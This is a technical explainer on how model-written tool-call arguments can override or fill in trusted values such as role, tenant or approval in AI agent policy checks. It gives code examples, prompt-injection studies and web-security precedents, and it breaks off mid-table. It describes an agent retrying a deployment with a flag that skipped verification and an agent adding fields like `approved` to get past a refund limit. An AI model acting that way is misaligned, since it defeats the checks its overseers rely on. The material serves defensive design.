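# Name collisions between model-supplied arguments and trusted values in AI agent policy checks

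## What a policy check reads when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step and uses other software to take actions such as looking up a record, sending an email or paying out money. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and the application runs the function. Many applications now use a policy check, which is code outside the model that allows or denies a tool call before it runs.

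A policy check bases its decision only on the values it reads. Some come from the model, such as the amount of a refund, and others come from the application, such as whether the logged-in user is a clerk or a supervisor. If both kinds of value share one set of names, a value from the model can end up where the check expects one from the application. The check can then make the wrong decision even if its rules are correct.

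### From the model's output to execution

Take an invented case. Several shops share one customer-support application, and the staff of each shop work with an agent that has a tool named `issue_refund`. A clerk asks the agent to refund a customer for a broken lamp. The model finds the order and writes:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "4471", "amount": 180 }
}
```

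OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs its own code with the input from that call, the application sends the output back, and the model either answers or makes more calls. A tool call contains a name and an object of arguments, both in that guide and in *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools.

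A policy check belongs in the third step, just before the code runs. The application first builds a policy input, the data structure that the check reads. For the refund, this input must contain more than what the model wrote. Suppose a clerk may refund up to $100 on the shop's own orders, and anything larger needs a supervisor's approval. The JSON above doesn't include who is logged in, which shop they work for or whether a supervisor has approved the refund, so the application adds those values before passing the input to the check. Here the amount is over the limit and nobody has approved it, so the check denies the call, the refund function never runs, and the model gets the refusal back as the result of its call. Some systems can also hold the call until a person decides.

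Human approval and written instructions to the model don't remove the need for this code. The MCP standard recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but people tire of reviewing calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of permissions in its coding agent, reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Microsoft tested agents whose only safeguard was written safety instructions, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, and more than one in four of the adversarial scenarios succeeded.

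Policy checks are therefore moving outside the model. The cloud provider AWS made one generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The best measurements so far of how well such a boundary works come from *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), by Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda. They ran 3,621 trials with four models against mock versions of two business systems, and counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden action went through. In their main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2% with the boundary in place, but the share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The paper's guarantees depend on several stated conditions, the first of which is that the platform attaches the agent's identity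 to the call from outside the arguments. Without that, the guarantees would not hold even if the policy rules were flawless.

### Who writes each field

For the refund, the policy input has six values, and they have different authors.

| Value | In the example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `issue_refund` | The model chooses it; the application matches it to a real function |
| Order number | 4471 | The model |
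| Amount | 180 | The model |
| User role | clerk | The application, from the login session |
| Tenant (which shop) | north | The application, from the login session |
| Approval | none yet | The application, when a supervisor approves |

The order number and the amount are model-supplied arguments. The model wrote their names and values in the tool call, so they are untrusted. Role, tenant and approval are trusted values because the application sets them from a source the model cannot write to. A supervisor makes the approval decision, and the check relies on the application's record of that decision, not on the model's claim that a supervisor has approved.

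Which values the model supplies depends partly on how a developer designs the tool. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example of a refund, if the user picked the order from a menu, the function should take no order number from the model, and code should pass the number instead. In the invented shop, the clerk describes the order in words, so the model has to supply the number.

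AWS's *Policy Overview* includes a real example similar to the invented tool. A gateway, the single point through which the agent reaches its tools, receives a login token with facts about the user and a tool call asking for a refund of 450 on order 12345. It turns these into a request with four parts. The principal, or who is asking, comes from the token. The action comes from the tool name, the resource is the gateway itself, and the arguments go under `context.input`. A sample rule lets one named user process refunds when `context.input.amount` is below 500. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, `context.input` contains the input parameters declared in the tool's definition, each with a type. A person reading the rule can tell from the path alone that the amount came with the call.

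Other published formats similarly keep the arguments in a separate field. Before Claude Code runs a tool, it can send a script JSON with the tool's name in `tool_name` and the arguments in `tool_input`, and the script can deny the call. A script that returns no decision has not approved the call, which then goes through the normal permission process, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. Agent Policy Specification's *ToolCallContext*, a proposed common format for policy inputs, has four top-level fields: the tool name, the arguments, metadata about the agent and session, and the message in which the model made the call.

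The message in that last field deserves no more trust than the arguments, because the model wrote both. In Anthropic's automatic approvals, a second model judges what the agent is about to do. That second model reads the user's messages and the bare tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

Millstone and colleagues write the policy input as a tuple, κ = (A, a, o, x, h). *A* is the agent's identity as the platform has bound it, *a* is the action, *o* is the resource it touches, *x* is the complete set of arguments, and *h* is the trusted outside state at the time of the decision. In the shop, the order number and amount belong in *x*, and a supervisor's recorded approval belongs in *h*. A trusted component called a connector translates the raw call into the typed action and resource, so a translation mistake would undermine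 the check as badly as a false argument.

### The tool name is a special case

The model supplies the tool name, as it does the arguments, but the policy check has to rely on that name to determine which rule applies. This is safe because the application controls the list of valid tools. It looks up the name, refuses it if no such tool exists, and otherwise gives the check the name of the function it will actually run. If the model picks a forbidden tool, the check receives that tool's real name and denies the call.

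Using separate copies of the tool name for the policy check and for dispatch is dangerous because the copies can differ. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard that covers calls over the web, puts the tool name in both the message body and a header called `Mcp-Name`, so that network equipment can route calls without parsing each message. A gateway might apply its rules to the header while the server runs the tool named in the body. The MCP project's design proposal therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request in which the two names differ, and it warns that a mismatch could let a caller evade security policies.

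The same proposal lets a server mark arguments, such as a tenant ID, that the client must copy into headers, but it states that a match is not enough. It says that no one may treat these values as trusted input for a security decision, because they come from tool-call arguments, and that the server needs to check a tenant ID against what the authenticated user may access. A matching header proves only that the two copies agree. That is enough for a tool name, because the server will run the tool with that name, but a matching tenant ID doesn't show whether the user belongs to that tenant.

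Tool names can also be ambiguous. Under MCP, they should be unique within a server, but two servers connected to the same application may each have a `search` tool. A policy rule written for one should not be applied to calls to the other. The standard recommends adding a prefix that identifies the server, but warns against using the server's self-reported name, since two servers may report the same one.

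### Why arguments count as untrusted

Millstone and colleagues treat a tool call's arguments as untrusted without presuming that the model is malicious. They assume the agent may propose any call and any arguments it can express, whether through an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of its task, and their guarantees don't depend on telling these apart. They don't trust the model, its prompt, text that tools return or the arguments, but they do trust the platform, the enforcement code and the backend. They assume an attacker can influence what the agent reads but cannot change the policy or forge the agent's identity.

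Attacks usually arrive through the web pages, emails and documents that an agent reads. Someone plants instructions in that material, a technique known as prompt injection, and the model cannot reliably tell them from its user's instructions. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such text can shape arguments. The researchers gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models a routine task, a synthetic customer profile and a memo claiming that the tool required details such as age and income. In 40 of the 90 sessions where an explicit policy prohibited it, the model put protected details into the arguments. Stricter wording lowered the rate but did not reliably bring it to zero. This is decent evidence that third-party text can determine what an argument contains, but the test was small and simulated, with one prompt per session and no real tool,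 so it shows little about how often this happens in practice.

Name collisions can happen by accident, without an attacker, because a model can include an argument name that the developer never defined. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its programming interfaces, warns that the model may produce invalid JSON and may "hallucinate parameters not defined by your function schema". The schema is the developer's declaration of which arguments a tool takes. OpenAI recommends keeping on its strict mode, which makes calls follow the schema reliably, but notes that strict mode switches off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn.

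A model can also supply unsafe arguments when it is simply trying to finish its task. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to somebody else. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with a flag that skipped verification. Nobody had attacked either agent. The second case is more worrying here because the agent supplied a setting that turned off a safeguard. An agent whose refund request was just refused for lack of approval has much the same reason to add a field called `approved`.

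### Namespace, collision, override, fill-in

A namespace is a set of names in which each name refers to one value, so it can contain only one `role`. Two namespaces can each contain a `role` without conflict, just as two shops can each have an order 4471.

A collision exists when an untrusted and a trusted source can both set the same name in one namespace. The code is faulty as soon as it allows this, even if every call so far has been harmless, so a reviewer can find the fault without waiting for a harmful call.

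Suppose the shop's application puts the model's arguments and its own values in one flat object. The login session gives the role as clerk, but the tool call also contains an argument named `role` with the value supervisor. If the check reads the argument, the result is an override, in which an untrusted value replaces a trusted value that was present. The application may also have set no approval field before a supervisor acts. If the call contains an argument with that name, the check reads it, and the result is a fill-in, in which an untrusted value stands in for a trusted value that was never set. Approval is also a control field, one that changes whether or how a check applies, so a single false approval can lift the $100 limit entirely. Which fault occurs depends on how the code combines its sources.

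### Harmful values under the right name

A name collision causes a policy check to attribute a value to the wrong source. Many other problems with tool calls can occur when the model sets a field it is allowed to set, but the value is harmful. For example, a model that is supposed to supply the order number for a $90 refund might supply the wrong one.

The check is meant to read fields that the model supplies, such as the amount that AWS's sample rule limits. Limiting the amount works because it is an instruction to the tool, which pays out the same figure that the check read, so a false figure gains nothing (provided that nothing alters it in between). A role is a factual claim about the user, and the refund function doesn't make anyone a supervisor, so a false role gets past the limit. An order number is partly an instruction and partly a claim, since it tells the tool what to act on but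 also implies that the user may touch that order. The MCP standard gives sensible advice for a similar case, the identifiers that models carry from one call to the next. On a server that authenticates its callers, such an identifier is only a name, and the server should verify the caller's right to it on every call. In the shop, that means looking up order 4471 and comparing its tenant with the one from the login session.

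Name collisions and improper disclosures need separate fixes. Dong and colleagues distinguish calls that fit a tool's interface from calls that the task, purpose and destination permit. In the disclosures they recorded, the model put protected data into fields that the tool accepted, so the calls fit the interface but were not permitted. Keeping model-supplied arguments in their own namespace would not have prevented these disclosures. Preventing them requires a rule about which data may go where.

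## How a model's argument takes the place of a trusted value

Let *T* be the set of names the policy check uses to look up trusted values, and let *A* be the set of names the model can write. Applications often put trusted and model-supplied values into one mapping, such as a Python dictionary or JavaScript object, which holds only one value per name. A shared mapping is safe only if *T* and *A* have no names in common (*A* ∩ *T* = ∅). Any name in both sets is a collision.

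Both sets are easy to underestimate. The refund tool declares only `order_id` and `amount`, but if the application copies every argument that arrives, *A* contains every possible name, including all of *T*. *A* shrinks to the two declared names only if code refuses or discards undeclared arguments. *T* contains every name the check treats as trusted, including names that the application sets only on some calls. It can also grow without any change to the application, because a new policy rule may refer to a field that no code sets yet.

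The nonprofit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and its closest entry, *CWE-501*, is broader than this condition. It covers any program that mixes trusted and untrusted data in one data structure, on the grounds that mixing makes it easier for programmers to trust unvalidated data by mistake. A flat object whose names are all distinct would meet the collision condition and still fall under that entry. The broader wording is sensible because distinct names may not stay distinct. A developer who later adds a `region` argument to a tool may not know that a policy rule already reads a trusted `region`.

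### The refund under three constructions

Take a simpler rule for the shop's refund tool: a refund over $100 needs the role manager. The login session gives the user's role as support. The tool call asks for a refund of $500 and contains an extra argument named `role`, with the value manager. The check should deny this call. Here are three ways to build its policy input in Python, where `**` copies the contents of one dictionary into another:

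```python
session   = {"role": "support", "tenant": "north"}
arguments = {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 500, "role": "manager"}

arguments_last = {**session, **arguments}
trusted_last   = {**arguments, **session}
separate       = {**session, "arguments": arguments}
```

| Construction | Role the check reads | Amount the check reads | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments merged last | manager, from the model | 500 | Allow (wrong) |
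| Trusted values merged last | support, from the session | 500 | Deny |
| Arguments in their own sub-object | support, from the session | 500, under `arguments` | Deny |

All three rows use the same rule, session and tool call. In the first row, the model's `role` replaces the session's. The last row keeps both roles under different paths, `role` and `arguments.role`, and the check reads the one it needs.

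The order matters because the usual ways of merging dictionaries in Python keep the last value when both contain the same name. *PEP 584* (D'Aprano and Bucher, 2019), the proposal that gave Python dictionaries a merge operator, lists several older operations that follow this rule and adopts it for the new one. It rejects raising an error in such cases because programmers would have to wrap every merge in error handling. That choice is reasonable for ordinary data, but in a policy input it means that an override happens without any warning.

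JavaScript works the same way. According to MDN's *Spread syntax (...)*, a reference page for web developers, when merged objects share a property name, the property takes the last value assigned but stays in the position where it was first set. This makes an override hard to spot in a log, because the merged object still shows `role` at the front, beside `tenant`, where the session's value would be.

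Programmers probably merge the model's arguments last because merging the most specific values last is good practice for settings. D'Aprano and Bucher give an example in which default settings come first, then the user's, then the workspace's, so that each more specific layer replaces the one before. They also show code from Requests, a Python library for web requests, that merges the settings of a single request over those of the session. To a programmer with this habit, the arguments of one tool call look like the most specific layer. But the user's role is not a default that a later layer is allowed to change.

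Reviewers also can't just check that the trusted values are on the right. Python's `ChainMap` groups several dictionaries and returns the first match it finds, so the trusted values have to come first. Code that adds a trusted value only if its name isn't already taken contains no merge, but it has the same effect as merging the model's arguments last.

Merging trusted values last causes a different problem when a tool has a legitimate argument with the same name as a trusted value. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `add_staff`, whose `role` argument specifies the new employee's role, and a support worker asks the agent to add a manager. The session's role replaces the argument, so the check receives "support" instead of "manager". A rule that restricts who may create managers can't apply, since the check's input doesn't show that the call would create one. No untrusted value has replaced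 a trusted one, but the check still evaluates the call incorrectly because one name can't hold both the requester's role and the new employee's role.

### Why the right merge order does not stop fill-in

The rule could require a manager's approval instead of a particular role for refunds over $100. The application would set `approved` to true when a manager approves and leave it unset until then. The check would deny a large refund if `approved` is missing, which works with an ordinary tool call.

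If the arguments contain `approved` with the value true, the result depends on whether the application has written anything under that name. Nobody has approved the refund in any of these cases:

| Construction | Application has set `approved` to false | Application has not set `approved` |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments merged last | Allow (override) | Allow (fill-in) |
| Trusted values merged last | Deny | Allow (fill-in) |
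| Arguments in their own sub-object | Deny | Deny |

Trusted values can win a merge only if they are there. The set notation makes the same point. For one tool call, let *M* be the names in the model's arguments and let *S* be the trusted names the application has actually set, so that *S* is a subset of *T*. Then:

- override is possible for the names in *M* ∩ *S*
- fill-in is possible for the names in *M* ∩ (*T* \ *S*), where *T* \ *S* means the trusted names that the application has left unset

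Merging the arguments last exposes both groups, while merging the trusted values last protects only the first group. Merging the trusted values last protects all of *T* only if the application sets every trusted name on every call. That is a much stronger requirement than getting the merge order right, and somebody has to check it again whenever a rule starts to read a new field.

A trusted name can be unset for many ordinary reasons. A background job has no logged-in user, so it has no role. A guest may have no tenant. The worst case is probably a session lookup that fails and returns an empty dictionary. *S* is then empty, but the merge still succeeds, and any trusted name in the arguments gets its value from the model. If the arguments were in their own sub-object, the same failure would leave the check with no role, and it would deny the refund.

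A small difference in how a programmer writes the approval field can decide the matter. MDN shows two ways of adding a property under a condition in JavaScript. Applied to the shop, where `approval` is the application's record of a manager's decision, they look like this:

```js
{ ...args, ...(approval ? { approved: true } : {}) }
{ ...args, approved: approval ? true : undefined }
```

When there is no approval, the first line adds no property, so a model-supplied `approved` remains. The second line always creates the property, so when there is no approval, `undefined` replaces the model's value. Many programmers would regard the two lines as equivalent. Even the second line is fragile, because JavaScript omits properties whose value is `undefined` when it converts an object to JSON. If the application sends its trusted values to another service as JSON and the merge happens there, the property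 is missing again.

Nesting can also let a model's argument fill in for a missing trusted value. Suppose the application groups its values under `user` and on some calls sets only the user's ID. JavaScript's spread syntax copies one level deep, so merging the application's `user` last replaces the model's entire `user` object, including any role. A recursive merge would keep the trusted ID but leave the model's `role` next to it, even though the outer names collide. The collision condition therefore has to hold for whole paths, such as `user.role`, wherever code merges below the top level.

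MITRE's catalogue treats fill-in as a weakness in its own right. CWE-454 describes programs that initialise critical internal variables from inputs that untrusted actors can modify, and it links this to the separate mistake of failing to initialise a variable at all. The example code in CWE-501 follows the same pattern. If the session has no username, the code stores the one from the web request without first checking that the user is logged in. The test for an existing username prevents an override but allows fill-in.

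Fill-in seems likely to outlast override in real code. A team that finds an override can swap two terms in a merge, rerun the failing case and see the check deny it. However, a model's argument could still fill in a missing approval. Tests with well-formed tool calls would not reveal this, because those calls have no argument with the approval field's name, so the check correctly denies them when approval is missing.

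### Automatic binding to function parameters

Some applications never merge anything and still have a collision. Many frameworks match the fields of a request to a function's parameters by name, which saves the developer from copying each field by hand. Suppose the shop's policy check is this function:

```python
def may_refund(amount, role, approved=False):
    return amount <= 100 or (role == "manager" and approved)
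```

This version requires both the role and an approval. The framework calls it with the role from the session and the fields from the tool call. The function's parameter list is the shared namespace, because any field named `approved` is passed to the `approved` parameter, whoever wrote it.

Python's rules for calls prevent half of the problem. According to Python's *5.3.4 Calls*, part of an older edition of the language reference, a call that supplies a parameter twice raises an error. If the framework passes the session's `role` explicitly and the model's arguments also contain a `role`, the call fails before the check can allow anything. But Python fills in default values only after it has processed all the arguments. If the application leaves `approved` to its default, a model-supplied `approved` fills that parameter first, so the default of false never applies. If the user really is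 a manager, the check then allows a large refund that nobody approved.

The protection against overrides disappears if the framework merges everything into one dictionary before calling the function with it. That dictionary has only one `role`, so Python doesn't raise an error for a duplicate argument.

In a review, the function itself looks fine because it has a safe default and a correct rule. The signs of trouble are a parameter list that mixes trusted and untrusted values without marking their source, and a call that passes a whole dictionary without naming any field. The reviewer has to find out which names the framework will bind and where their values come from.

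### Parameters hidden from the model

The refund function also needs a `tenant` value, which identifies the shop it is acting for. Following OpenAI's advice about values the application already has, a developer may leave `tenant` out of the schema shown to the model and have the application add it as an injected value after the model writes the call.

Hiding a parameter from the tool description the model reads does not change which arguments the code accepts, and *A* depends only on what the code accepts. Models sometimes produce arguments that no schema declares, as OpenAI warns developers, so a hidden parameter's name can appear in a call even if nobody planned it.

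The outcome then depends on how the application injects `tenant`. If it always overwrites `tenant` before the policy check runs, both the check and the tool get the session's value. If it adds `tenant` only when the arguments lack one, the model's value stays. Suppose, in this second case, that the user works for the north shop, the order belongs to the south shop, and the model sets `tenant` to south. The tenant rule is correct, but it compares the order's tenant with the model's value instead of the session's, finds a match, and allows a north employee to refund a south order.

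The check and the tool can also use different values because of timing. If the check runs before the session's tenant is injected, it reads the tenant supplied by the model, while the tool later runs with the session's tenant. The check therefore evaluates a different call from the one that runs.

A reviewer would see two parameter lists for one tool, the schema and the function's signature, with `tenant` only in the second. Some code will remove the name from the schema. The reviewer should look for matching code that rejects or removes the name in incoming arguments. If that code is missing, the parameter is hidden from the model, but the model's arguments can still include it.

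### Forwarding a whole parameter object

The collision can also occur after the first check, in a component that the agent application calls. Suppose the application checks each refund and then passes it to an internal refund service. That service has a control field, `skip_approval`, so that a nightly job can pay out refunds that managers approved during the day. The service trusts the field because only internal programs can call the service.

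The agent application is an internal program too. If it forwards the entire arguments object, the refund service cannot distinguish a `skip_approval` that a colleague's job set on purpose from one that a model wrote. The first check may have worked correctly, allowing the call on the assumption that the refund service would require a manager's approval before paying. The error occurs in the refund service, which skips that step.

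Because later components also read the object, *T* has to include every name that any of them trusts when it comes from this sender, in addition to the agent application's own trusted names. The people who maintain the agent application may not know what those other names are. For example, the refund service's team could add a new control field and create a collision in a program they have never seen.

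The code that reads JSON can make the problem harder to notice. Duende Software's *Harden Your .NET JSON Deserialization with System.Text.Json and JsonSerializerOptions.Strict* (2026) points out that Microsoft's standard JSON library for .NET silently drops fields that the program's data type doesn't define, by default, and calls this dangerous at a trust boundary. If the policy check reads the tool call into a type with only an order number and an amount, its copy won't include the extra field. If the application then forwards that copy, the refund service won't receive the field. If it forwards the original JSON, which is often simpler to write, the refund service receives a field that was never checked.

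Forwarding may be a single line of code that passes the arguments object to a client library. That line contains no field names, so a search for `skip_approval` in the agent application finds nothing. The reviewer has to open the receiving service and list the fields it reads. A model's argument could fill in any control field that the sender doesn't set.

### Repeated names and different spellings

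The remaining route needs two components that read the same JSON differently. This can happen when a name appears twice in one object, which JSON allows. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, states that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. It describes the behaviour of software that receives an object with duplicate names as unpredictable. Many implementations report only the last value, others report an error, and some report all the values.

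ECMA-404, a parallel standard for JSON, does not even recommend that names be unique. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported this difference as a mistake in RFC 8259, and the report was rejected the next day. RFC 8259 explains that ECMA-404 allows several practices that the RFC advises against. So a developer cannot assume that a repeated name will cause an error.

An application that builds the policy input as text, by appending the trusted fields to the model's JSON, may produce an object that contains `role` twice. The parser then determines which value the policy check uses. A parser that keeps the last value would give the check the session's role, and the $500 refund would be denied. One that keeps the first would give it the model's value, and the refund would be allowed. Both kinds of parser have been widely used. Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate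 keys in JSON objects*, reported that the MySQL database kept only the first value and asked for it to keep the last instead.

Two parsers can also read the same call differently when no trusted name appears in it. Suppose the model's arguments contain `amount` twice, first as 90 and then as 500. If the policy check keeps the first and the refund tool keeps the last, the check allows a $90 refund and the tool pays $500. This defeats the limit, although it isn't strictly a collision, since both values come from the model.

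Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, tested 41 parsers from ten programming languages and two database engines and found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the pairs. They chose their starting cases by hand from known trouble spots and counted malformed and ambiguous JSON of every kind, so the result is weak evidence of how often parsers disagree on ordinary messages or on repeated names in particular. It is still a good reason not to assume that two parsers agree, especially when the check and the tool are written in different languages.

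Different spellings cause a similar split. In *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (2025), Tsai, Martí and colleagues explain that the Go programming language's older JSON package ignores capitalisation when it matches names to a program's fields, which they call a potential security vulnerability. Suppose the shop's application removes any argument spelled exactly `role`, and a policy check written in Go reads the rest. An argument named `Role` passes the filter and ends up in the check's role field. If the session's role is missing, this is a fill-in. If both are present, the JSON contains two different names, but the check reads them into the same field.

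The same package also accepts repeated names. Its replacement, which became a regular part of Go with version 1.27 in August 2026, rejects them and respects capitalisation by default. According to Linuxiac's *Go 1.27 Released with Generic Methods, JSON v2, and Faster Memory Allocation*, the older package keeps its existing behaviour and nobody has to switch. Upgrading Go therefore does not by itself change how an existing check reads its input. The new package has an optional setting, described in the Go source code, that ignores capitals, dashes and underscores when matching names. If several fields match, the one declared first in the program takes precedence.

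In JSON, any character can appear as itself or as a numeric code, so the same name can be spelled in more than one way. Bray warns that software which compares names without first converting these codes may wrongly treat two spellings of one name as different. For example, the widely used JSON library in .NET did not, according to Microsoft, convert the codes in certain special property names before version 9, so names that its validation should have refused could get through.

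The collision condition therefore depends on how each component interprets names. Let *f*<sub>c</sub>(*n*) be the field that component *c* assigns to a written name *n*. For every component *c* that reads the object, *f*<sub>c</sub>(*a*) must differ from *f*<sub>c</sub>(*t*) for all names *a* in *A* and *t* in *T*. A filter that compares raw text checks this condition only for its own mapping of names to fields.

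A reviewer can look for two signs. One is a program that parses the tool call, checks the result, and then sends the original text to another program, which parses it again. The other is code that compares names exactly, followed by code that matches them less strictly. Tools that warn about duplicate names in source code are unlikely to help, because the names in a tool call don't exist until the model writes them. For example, the *Duplicate property* rule in CodeQL, an automated code checker, flags a JavaScript object that defines the same property twice in the source.

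## The same mistake in older software

Web developers ran into name collisions long before AI agents existed. A web application also combines untrusted values from the visitor's request with values it sets itself, and programmers have repeatedly put both under one set of names. Five cases are well documented, and their fixes have been in use for years, so they provide evidence about which kinds last.

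### PHP's register_globals

PHP, a programming language for building web pages, used to let both the programmer and the visitor set a script's variables. A setting called `register_globals`, which was on by default, turned every form field sent by the visitor's browser into a variable of the same name before the script's first line ran. This saved the programmer some typing, but it also let a visitor create a variable with almost any name.

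PHP's announcement of version 4.1.0, from 2001, describes the problem with `register_globals`. Suppose a script sets `$authenticated` to true when a visitor logs in successfully, and otherwise doesn't set it. With `register_globals` on, a request field called `authenticated` gives the variable a value before the script starts, and a failed login leaves that value in place. This is a fill-in, since the request supplies a value that the script didn't set. Any value the script did assign replaced the visitor's, because the script ran afterwards. Trusted values therefore came last, which is the safer merge order, but the announcement still reports that "quite a few" PHP applications were exploitable because of `register_globals`.

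The lasting fix was to give each source of input its own array. A script now reads a value from the web address as `$_GET["name"]`, and values that the server has stored about the visitor are in `$_SESSION`. A form field can no longer become `$authenticated` unless the programmer writes code to copy it there. These arrays arrived in 2001, but the old setting took another decade to disappear:

| PHP version | Year | Status of `register_globals` |
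|---|---|---|
| 4.1.0 | 2001 | On by default, with the separate arrays available |
| 4.2.0 | 2002 | Off by default |
| 5.3 | 2009 | Deprecated |
| 5.4 | 2012 | Removed |

PHP deliberately delayed removing `register_globals`. The 2001 announcement said that PHP had no plans to remove the setting, because most of the world's PHP code relied on it. Version 4.2.0 turned it off by default, but existing installations kept it if their configuration file turned it on. *Removal of deprecated features* (Nielsen, 2010) proposed the removal that took effect in version 5.4, which InfoQ's *PHP 5.4 Drops Register Globals, Adds Traits* (2012) dates to March 2012. Other software still had to allow for servers running old versions. *Changeset 47612* (desrosj, 2020) shows that WordPress, the publishing system, retired its function for undoing the effects of `register_globals` only in April 2020.

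Programmers can also recreate the problem by hand. PHP still has a function that copies the contents of an array into variables, and the manual page for it, PHP's *extract*, warns against using it on untrusted data. Its options happen to separate override from fill-in very neatly:

| Option | If the variable exists | If it doesn't exist | What untrusted input can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `EXTR_OVERWRITE` (the default) | Replace it | Create it | Override and fill-in |
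| `EXTR_SKIP` | Keep it | Create it | Fill-in |
| `EXTR_IF_EXISTS` | Replace it | Do nothing | Override |
| `EXTR_PREFIX_ALL` | Create a prefixed variable | Create a prefixed variable | Neither, if no trusted name starts with the prefix |

The manual recommends that programmers who use the function on untrusted data anyway choose an option that doesn't overwrite existing variables, such as `EXTR_SKIP`. That would not have protected the login script, because its variable did not exist yet.

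As with the shop's `approved` field, always setting `$authenticated` to false first would have closed the gap, but PHP's developers decided they could not count on every programmer to remember every variable. If an agent framework starts with a shared namespace, removing it later will probably be hard because other people's code will depend on it.

### Mass assignment in Ruby on Rails

In the month that PHP removed `register_globals`, a very similar fault caused a public row about Ruby on Rails, a popular web application framework. A Rails application stores database records with named attributes. Users supply some attributes through a form, and the application is supposed to set others itself, such as which account owns the record. A Rails feature called mass assignment let a developer update a record from an entire form in one line, and the form fields had the same names as the record's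 attributes.

*GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate* (Willis, 2012) reports that Rails by default let a form set any attribute. Developers could restrict this by adding `attr_protected`, which listed forbidden attributes, or `attr_accessible`, which listed permitted ones. An article had already pointed out in 2008 that four of the five most popular Rails applications were vulnerable.

On March 1, 2012, developer Egor Homakov asked the Rails project how it could force applications to list their permitted attributes. A Rails developer closed the request, saying that the consensus favoured the existing default and that developers were responsible for securing their own applications. Homakov then demonstrated the problem on GitHub, which was built with Rails and hosted the Rails source code.

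The weak point was a form for updating a public key, which identifies a user who uploads code. The user was supposed to supply the key, and GitHub to decide whose key it was. But the form also accepted the owner's ID, which Exploit Intel's *CVE 2012 2055* calls `user_id`. Since a key already on file has an owner, the submitted ID overrode the existing one. On March 4, Homakov used this flaw to gain the right to change the Rails source code, and added a harmless file to it.

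According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*, the root cause was a failure to check incoming form parameters properly. GitHub released a fix 64 minutes after Homakov's change and found three affected accounts in its logs, two of which appeared to be tests. It suspended Homakov but then found no malicious intent, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012).

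Within hours, a Rails developer committed a change that made `attr_accessible` compulsory. On March 21, Rails creator David Heinemeier Hansson announced a more lasting fix, which would become the default in Rails 4.0 (dhh, 2012, *Strong parameters*). It moved the list of permitted names out of the record's definition and into the code that handles each request. The right list depends on who is making the request. For example, an administrator's page may let someone change a person's role, which a public profile page should not allow. Rails also raises an error if a developer passes on form data without listing any permitted names, so forgetting the list breaks the page instead of exposing the record.

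Ruby on Rails' official documentation for *Action Controller Parameters* has an example that closely resembles the shop's problem. The incoming data contains a name, an age and a role of "admin". The code permits only the name and age, so the person's role is still "user" after the update.

Strong parameters in Rails marked permission on the object that held the form data. Johannes warned in *strong parameters safety issue enables accidental mass assignment* that this mark could disappear when code transformed the object, and suggested storing the list of permitted names separately. An agent application runs the same risk if it marks an arguments object as "checked" and then copies or reshapes it.

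The weakness affects much more than Rails. MITRE's *CWE-915* covers any program that takes input specifying several attributes of an object and doesn't control which ones the input may change. Users of the Spring and ASP.NET frameworks call this autobinding. *CWE-915* advises developers to prefer lists of permitted names to lists of forbidden ones, but its advice for Rails is out of date because it still recommends the two older macros. Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) explains that the security nonprofit OWASP combines mass assignment with excessive data exposure in its entry API3:2023, which covers both reading and writing properties without permission. *API 03:2023*, a summary of that entry, describes the typical cause as code that turns whatever it receives into an object and stores it.

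Other software still had this mistake after Rails was fixed. GCVE's vulnerability database page, *Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes*, links 363 reported vulnerabilities to CWE-915, including at least one from May 2026. Fewer than 363 of these are mass assignment, because MITRE's entry also covers programs that rebuild whole objects from untrusted data.

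For the refund tool, the equivalent of strong parameters is a list that permits `order_id` and `amount`. The application also has to decide what to do with any other argument. Rails normally drops it and, during development, logs it, but makandra's *Rails*, a note for developers, mentions a setting that raises an error instead. An error is usually better for an agent. If the model adds an undeclared `dry_run` argument to preview a refund and the application silently drops it, the application issues a real refund.

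### HTTP parameter pollution

A web address can carry named parameters after a question mark, such as `?order=4471&mode=standard`, where `&` separates the parameters. An application often builds such an address by combining parameters the programmer wrote with another whose value is the visitor's text. If the application doesn't encode that text, an `&` in it ends the value and starts a new parameter. The visitor chooses the new parameter's name, which may match one the programmer wrote.

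Stefano Di Paola and Luca Carettoni presented this problem at an OWASP conference in Poland on May 14, 2009. Di Paola's announcement, *Http Parameter Pollution a new web attack category* (Minded Security, 2009), defines HTTP parameter pollution as the ability to "override or add" parameters by injecting the characters that separate them. In *HTTP Parameter Pollution* (2009), Carettoni reported finding such flaws in well-known products, including Ask.com and Yahoo! Mail Classic.

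What happens next depends on how the receiving software treats a repeated name. Barnett (2009), in *HTTP Parameter Pollution*, advised developers who didn't know how their own application would respond to find out quickly. There are three common answers. If `amount` appears twice in a request to the shop, first as 90 and then as 500, the usual methods of reading it give these results:

| Software | Rule | Value of `amount` |
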